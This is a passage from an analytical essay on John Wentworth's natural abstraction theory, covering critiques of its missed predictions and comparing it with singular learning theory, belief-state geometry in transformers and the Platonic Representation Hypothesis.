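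Wentworth replied that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than produce results that are hard to attack. He thought academic incentives push people much too far towards producing results of that kind. In his view, theorists add arbitrary assumptions to publish a complete proof, even if the assumptions fit reality badly, and experimenters prefer one bulletproof result to many informative ones. He ran experiments when they helped him decide between possible answers, and saw no need to make his unfinished work easy to criticise where he already expected to change it.

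Jenner agreed with much of this, and admitted he had put things in his own papers only to make them defensible. But he thought more precision would help Wentworth find true and useful results sooner. He also warned of the opposite failure, in which people "constantly think about important problems but never get any concrete results" that anyone can use.

Wentworth was right not to spend 2022 polishing every detail of his early proofs about infinite systems. By the end of 2023, he and Lorell had replaced that approach with natural latents, so he would have wasted much of the effort.

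The invalid theorem of August 2025 supports Jenner. If Wentworth and Lorell had used more precise arithmetic to recheck the cases they blamed on rounding errors, they could have found the problem without any critic's help, before they relied on the theorem in their September paper.

Precise reports also help other people contribute. Under the September 2021 post, a reader asked whether there was a plan for the experiments, including the software and computing power. The reply in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* was that this information would follow "when the time comes". Wentworth published only a line or so about each of the 2022 experiments. Outsiders had no design to copy or numerical result to improve on, so he and Lorell were more likely to have to do everything themselves.

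The critics suggest relying on ordinary interpretability. Even if that settles the question of universality, researchers will still have to measure whether the shared concepts satisfy redundancy and mediation.

### Interest in the theory fades

In a later review of the critique, Jenner still agreed with its objections and was proud of how it had separated the theory's claims, but he wasn't sure it had been very useful or influential. He had wanted to write it partly because newcomers to AI safety were excited about natural abstractions, and some were too optimistic about the progress. He thought people were discussing the subject much less by the time of his review.

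Jenner suggested several reasons. Wentworth was writing less about natural abstractions and no longer taught in MATS, a training programme through which many junior researchers had learned about his ideas. Newer kinds of work had also attracted a lot of excitement, including testing models for dangerous abilities, controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and deliberately training small models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Jenner added that people might have become pessimistic about natural abstractions without saying so publicly, or that his impression might be wrong.

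Fading interest may help explain why nobody is known to have run the MNIST experiment that Jenner and his colleagues proposed in 2023, since newcomers who want quick, measurable results can find them more easily in the newer fields. If so, the shortage of predictions is partly self-sustaining, because a theory without measurements attracts fewer people who might make some. Fading interest can't have caused the missed deadlines of 2021 and 2022, because the decline Jenner describes came after the group wrote its critique in early 2023.

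Jenner also regretted that the critique hadn't conveyed a more basic disagreement. In the comments, he and Wentworth seemed to agree on most of the specific objections, but Jenner found Wentworth's writing about the theory "wildly more optimistic" than his own views. The table supports Jenner, because although Wentworth was usually candid about missing a target, he often set the next one by assuming that the latest theoretical result would hold up and be easy to apply.

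Kosoy's diagnosis, that the theory pays too little attention to how minds learn, also fits the record. Wentworth says that by the end of 2025 he had spent the previous few years mainly on properties of the physical world, and understood much less about how training puts those properties into a network. Predictions about trained networks would have to come from that second part of the theory.

### Too few examples, or no formula to find?

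Two commenters on the 2025 update had a more fundamental explanation. The first, who had stopped following the research closely in the summer of 2024, thought it repeated the mistake Francis Bacon attributed to Aristotle's followers, who jumped from a few examples straight to a general theory. The commenter thought the work on natural latents treated importantly different things as the same, such as a particular tree and the general concept of a tree. This distinction is elementary in the formal study of meaning. The commenter recommended studying individual words in detail, then groups of similar words, and generalising slowly.

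The second commenter agreed, and also doubted that there is any single theory of concepts to discover. They compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. A strong economy depends on many separate ideas, and a mind's ability to form concepts probably does too. The commenter guessed that about 10,000 people in history had advanced our understanding of concepts at least as much as Wentworth and Lorell, and later said the number might be closer to 1,000. They also thought Wentworth was very likely among the ten people who had publicly shown the best understanding of alignment. The first commenter read the 10,000 figure as a count of contributions and strongly disagreed with it.

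Wentworth had answered similar doubts in 2023. As a student, he too had believed that evolved systems were too messy for anyone to understand in depth. He changed his mind after reading a textbook on biological circuits by the systems biologist Uri Alon. Real gene networks look quite different from random ones and contain many patterns that people can understand, even though random mutations can easily connect almost any pair of the proteins that switch genes on and off. He also gave the example of mutual information, a precise definition of a vague idea, how much you can learn about one thing from another, that works almost everywhere.

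As for the number of examples, he and Lorell regularly discussed how their mathematics would apply to awkward cases. They had also tried out ideas on the Game of Life, the Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbours) and equations for chemicals that spread and react. These examples are more varied than the comparison with Aristotle's followers suggests, but all three are simple systems with rules that fit in a few lines, and none includes concepts such as dogs, justice or the number three.

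A commenter on the 2023 plan also drew on biology, but to argue the other side, comparing the front fins of fish with the flippers of dolphins. They do similar jobs, but a fish's fin has parallel rays moved by muscles in the body, while a dolphin's flipper contains finger bones inherited from an ancestor that walked on land. The task strongly favours having some structure that steers, but only weakly favours any particular one. If concepts are like fins, a theorist might be able to predict that every capable network will recognise trees, but not how it will represent them internally.

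We can't tell from the missed deadlines which side is right, because they would have been missed whether the formula is very hard to find or doesn't exist. The complaint about examples does have some support. After a reader asked about the atoms in a dog, Wentworth or Lorell conceded that neither version of their redundancy condition suits most everyday concepts. "Dog" had been one of their standard examples from the start, so they could have discovered this much earlier by working through one familiar concept in full.

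## Did rival theories produce testable numbers, and why?

Researchers in three other areas published measurements of trained networks while Wentworth was developing natural abstraction theory. Singular learning theory provides a measure of how complex a network's solution is. Computational mechanics predicts how a network should arrange its beliefs about the source of its data. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that increasingly capable networks come to represent the world in the same way, and its supporters measure the similarity between networks directly.

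### A number for complexity

Singular learning theory starts from the fact that you can change a network's parameters in many ways without making its predictions worse. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this into a quantity that researchers can estimate for a single trained network. Take the trained parameters and consider all nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of theirs. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

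V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, w1 and w2. If the loss is w1² + w2², halving the tolerance halves the area of acceptable settings, so λ is 1. If the loss is w1²w2⁴, halving the area requires cutting the tolerance to a sixteenth, so λ is 1/4. The second network's parameters can vary far more while the loss stays within tolerance, and in this sense its solution is simpler. The coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify an acceptable setting each time the tolerance is halved.

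The coefficient matters because of a theorem by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe about Bayesian learners, which consider every possible setting and weigh each by how well it explains the data. After n examples, such a learner favours the region of settings with the lowest free energy,

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. Suppose one region has a coefficient of 10, and another has a coefficient of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The learner prefers the simpler region until it has seen about 43,000 examples, then switches abruptly to the more accurate one.

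Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander at random, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the starting point. Their estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) · (average loss while wandering − loss at the start).

With a million examples, an average increase of 0.001 gives a coefficient of about 72. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because mathematicians have worked out the true coefficients for these. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. For an ordinary image classifier the true value is unknown, so they could only compare estimates with one another. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new pictures.

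Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient while training a language model with about three million parameters. They divided the training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off, then searched for changes in the network during each stage. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens. By step 17,000 it had formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came next. Training runs from other random starting points went through similar stages.

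The match is interesting but loose. The researchers used the theory to choose when to look, but their ideas of what to look for came partly from earlier studies of similar networks. They found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. The coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, whereas coefficients rise in their examples of Bayesian learning, and they know of no theory that fully explains the fall.

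Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested a more definite prediction on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If a solution is simple, its parameters should tolerate coarse rounding. They argued that the number of bits needed per parameter, for a fixed increase in loss, should rise linearly with the coefficient. They rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.98).

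A curve or a shapeless cloud of points would have counted against them, so this was a real test, though not a strict one. The fits leave out some stages of training. The derivation assumes a small tolerance and concerns bits, while the reported line is for the number of values each parameter can take, which is two raised to the number of bits. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the sampling setup and probably differ from the true coefficients.

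All this work draws on a theorem about Bayesian learners, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects as a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the connection to stages in ordinary training conjectural, and Hoogland and colleagues use it only as an analogy. One reply, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) adopts, is to treat the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a small Bayesian model. That gives the coefficient a meaning at every step, but it doesn't explain how training moves from one neighbourhood to the next. The commenter on John Wentworth's 2025 update who raised this objection expects the time taken to reach a region to depend mostly on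 how wide the routes into it are, which the region's size doesn't determine.

The objection weakens forecasts more than it weakens measurements, because researchers can still measure how complex a solution is regardless of what led gradient descent to it.

### Beliefs about a source that researchers built

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made a prediction about activations in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states at random and emit a token with each move.

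One of their examples is a three-state process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows the rules but not the current state starts by assigning each state a probability of one third. After seeing "01", the observer is certain that the random bit comes next, while after seeing "10", the observer is evenly split between the state that always emits 0 and the state that always emits 1. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases.

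The observer's probabilities for the hidden states make up a belief state, η. When token x arrives, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1),

where T(x) is the table of probabilities for emitting x while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, implies that an optimal predictor must keep track of this information. Shai and colleagues predicted that a linear function of a transformer's activations would recover it.

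Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points the observer can reach form a fractal. After training a transformer on next-token prediction alone, they fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical distance of about 0.02 in the triangle.

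To check whether a regression on 64 activations could produce any shape, Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief state went with which input, and the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, the error was about the same as before. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the design of the network alone didn't produce it.

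In Mess3, though, belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that tracked only next-token probabilities would produce the same picture. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that records whether they differ, avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

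No single layer of that network held the full geometry, and Shai and colleagues found it only when they combined the activations of all the layers. Their explanation is that the network can drop distinctions it no longer needs before the final layer. This is sensible, but it gives a tester some freedom over which layers to examine. The theory also doesn't require a linear encoding. Somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Like the theory of natural latents, computational mechanics therefore doesn't specify how a network encodes information. Shai and colleagues guessed that the encoding would be linear, which any regression program could check.

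Later, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reported the same geometry in both transformers and recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extended the result to sources with several independent parts. Three independent three-state processes have 27 joint states, so a joint belief takes 26 dimensions, while three separate beliefs take only six. The paper's hypothesis is that transformers tend to use separate beliefs even where a joint belief would be more accurate. This resembles Wentworth's claim that minds track a gear's speed and temperature separately, except that here researchers can count the dimensions.

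In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues moved from small purpose-trained networks to six open language models with up to about nine billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed, with no further training. Linear decoders recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while decoders for shuffled or random beliefs did extremely badly. When the team edited the part of the activations that held the belief, the models' predictions stayed about as good if the edit preserved the right belief, but became much worse if it put in an unrelated one.

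These models predicted less well than an ideal observer would. They typically did about as well as a rule that looks back at most four or five tokens, although their activations contained enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. That choice is fair when testing a theory of good prediction, but the high scores don't apply to processes in general. A decoder trained on one process also recovered belief states for related processes better than the theory implied, so the activations must contain some information that isn't specific to a single process.

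In all of these experiments, researchers built the source and calculated the right answer before looking inside the network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies interacting agents, contrasts this method with trying to infer an unknown world model from behaviour. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much harder the search is without a known source. It looked for belief-like triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in a pretrained language model. Of 13 candidate clusters, three passed the main test and only one had support from both prediction and intervention.

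These results usually don't count as evidence for natural latents, because the belief state usually fails one of the conditions for being one. Let X be the tokens so far and Y the tokens to come. The belief state is a function of X and accounts for all the dependence between X and Y, so the mediation error and one deterministic redundancy error are zero. But Y usually doesn't reveal what an observer believed earlier, so the second redundancy condition fails, as it does for Mess3. An exception is the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, where a long stretch of either past or future reveals the position in the cycle. The position is therefore very nearly an exact natural latent, and it carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A network that tracked it would be consistent with both theories.

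### How alike are networks?

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, and the survey of AI safety research that covers natural abstractions lists their paper among the field's outputs. Their test compares how two models group the same items. Suppose you show 1,024 pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, you list the ten other pairs with the closest activations in each model. The score is the average share of pairs that appear on both lists, so the test doesn't need a source with known states. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that the score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical lists.

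Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh's group found higher scores for better language models, but the highest was only about 0.16. They left open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still unexplained.

Two models could reach the reported score of 0.16 by sharing only a few coarse categories. If both sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 equal groups, and each item's ten neighbours are drawn at random, independently for each model, from the 63 other items in its group, the expected score is 10/63, or 0.16. With a million items and the same 16 groups, the score would drop below 0.0002. This may be why *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the trend towards higher scores for better language models weakens as the collection grows from about a thousand items to a million.

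The size of the networks also distorts the comparison. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores by itself. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items to find the score each pair of networks would get by chance. Most of the convergence then disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. Agreement about nearest neighbours survived, even between images and text, but agreement about the distances to them did not.

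Two networks can agree on which points are nearest neighbours but disagree on distances. If one network places three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, each point has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the third point is much farther from the others in the second. The classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues built with nearly equal outputs might pass a neighbour test for a similar reason, since items could stay in the same cluster while the clusters changed places. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised argument behind the hypothesis implies matching distances, so the surviving evidence supports a weaker claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment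 Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers also disagree about what the networks are converging to.

These results give the universality hypothesis some support. Years earlier, Wentworth had expected different networks to converge, and scores no better than chance among capable networks would have counted against that expectation. But the score did not come from his theory, which also predicted no value for it. Scores of 0.05, 0.16 and 0.9 are all compatible with "approximately the same abstract concepts", and so is a rise or fall in the score when the collection grows. To derive an expected score, the theory would have to specify which items share a natural latent, much as the 16 imaginary groups do.

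### What the other theories gave up

The table compares the three programmes by the standard for predictions that the first section set out.

| Requirement | Singular learning theory | Belief states | Platonic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | A network's parameters and loss | Hidden states of a source, and activations | Two networks' activations for the same items |
| Computable score | Estimated learning coefficient | Error or R² of a linear fit | Share of common neighbours |
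| Threshold fixed beforehand | None stated | None stated | None stated, though shuffling shows the chance level |
| Known right answer | In deep linear networks and a few other models | Yes, when researchers build the source | No |

None of the three meets the whole standard. The lack of a threshold mattered little for the belief-state experiments, because the fits were close to perfect and the shuffled controls fit very poorly. It matters much more for a score of 0.16, which readers could interpret as either success or failure.

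Each programme arrived at something measurable by giving up detail about what networks learn. The learning coefficient is a single number for a network or part of one, and it doesn't identify what the network has learned, so a network that translates French and one that plays chess could have the same coefficient. The neighbour score works on ordinary networks and real photographs, but it doesn't identify what the networks have in common.

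Shai and colleagues kept the content but gave up realism by using sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, they expect a full belief state to need more dimensions than the network has, and calculating the ideal observer's beliefs would take too much computation. Their target was also easier, because computational mechanics needs only a summary of the past information that helps predict the future, and such a summary always exists. By contrast, a natural latent has to be recoverable from each variable in a pair, and many pairs have none except a copy or a constant.

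Unlike the other three theories, natural abstraction theory is meant to find the summaries that suit a physical system whose hidden states nobody has listed, and to guarantee that other minds' concepts contain those summaries.

That ambition explains why the theory predicts no number for "tree", but it doesn't explain why it predicts none for something simpler. Shai and colleagues, who published in 2024, also had a general theory that nobody can apply in full to language. They picked a source small enough to solve exactly, trained a network on it and ran a linear regression. That year, Wentworth and Lorell also had a source they could solve exactly, the 24 noisy measurements of one number. They calculated its natural latent to three decimal places, but they aren't known to have trained a network on it.
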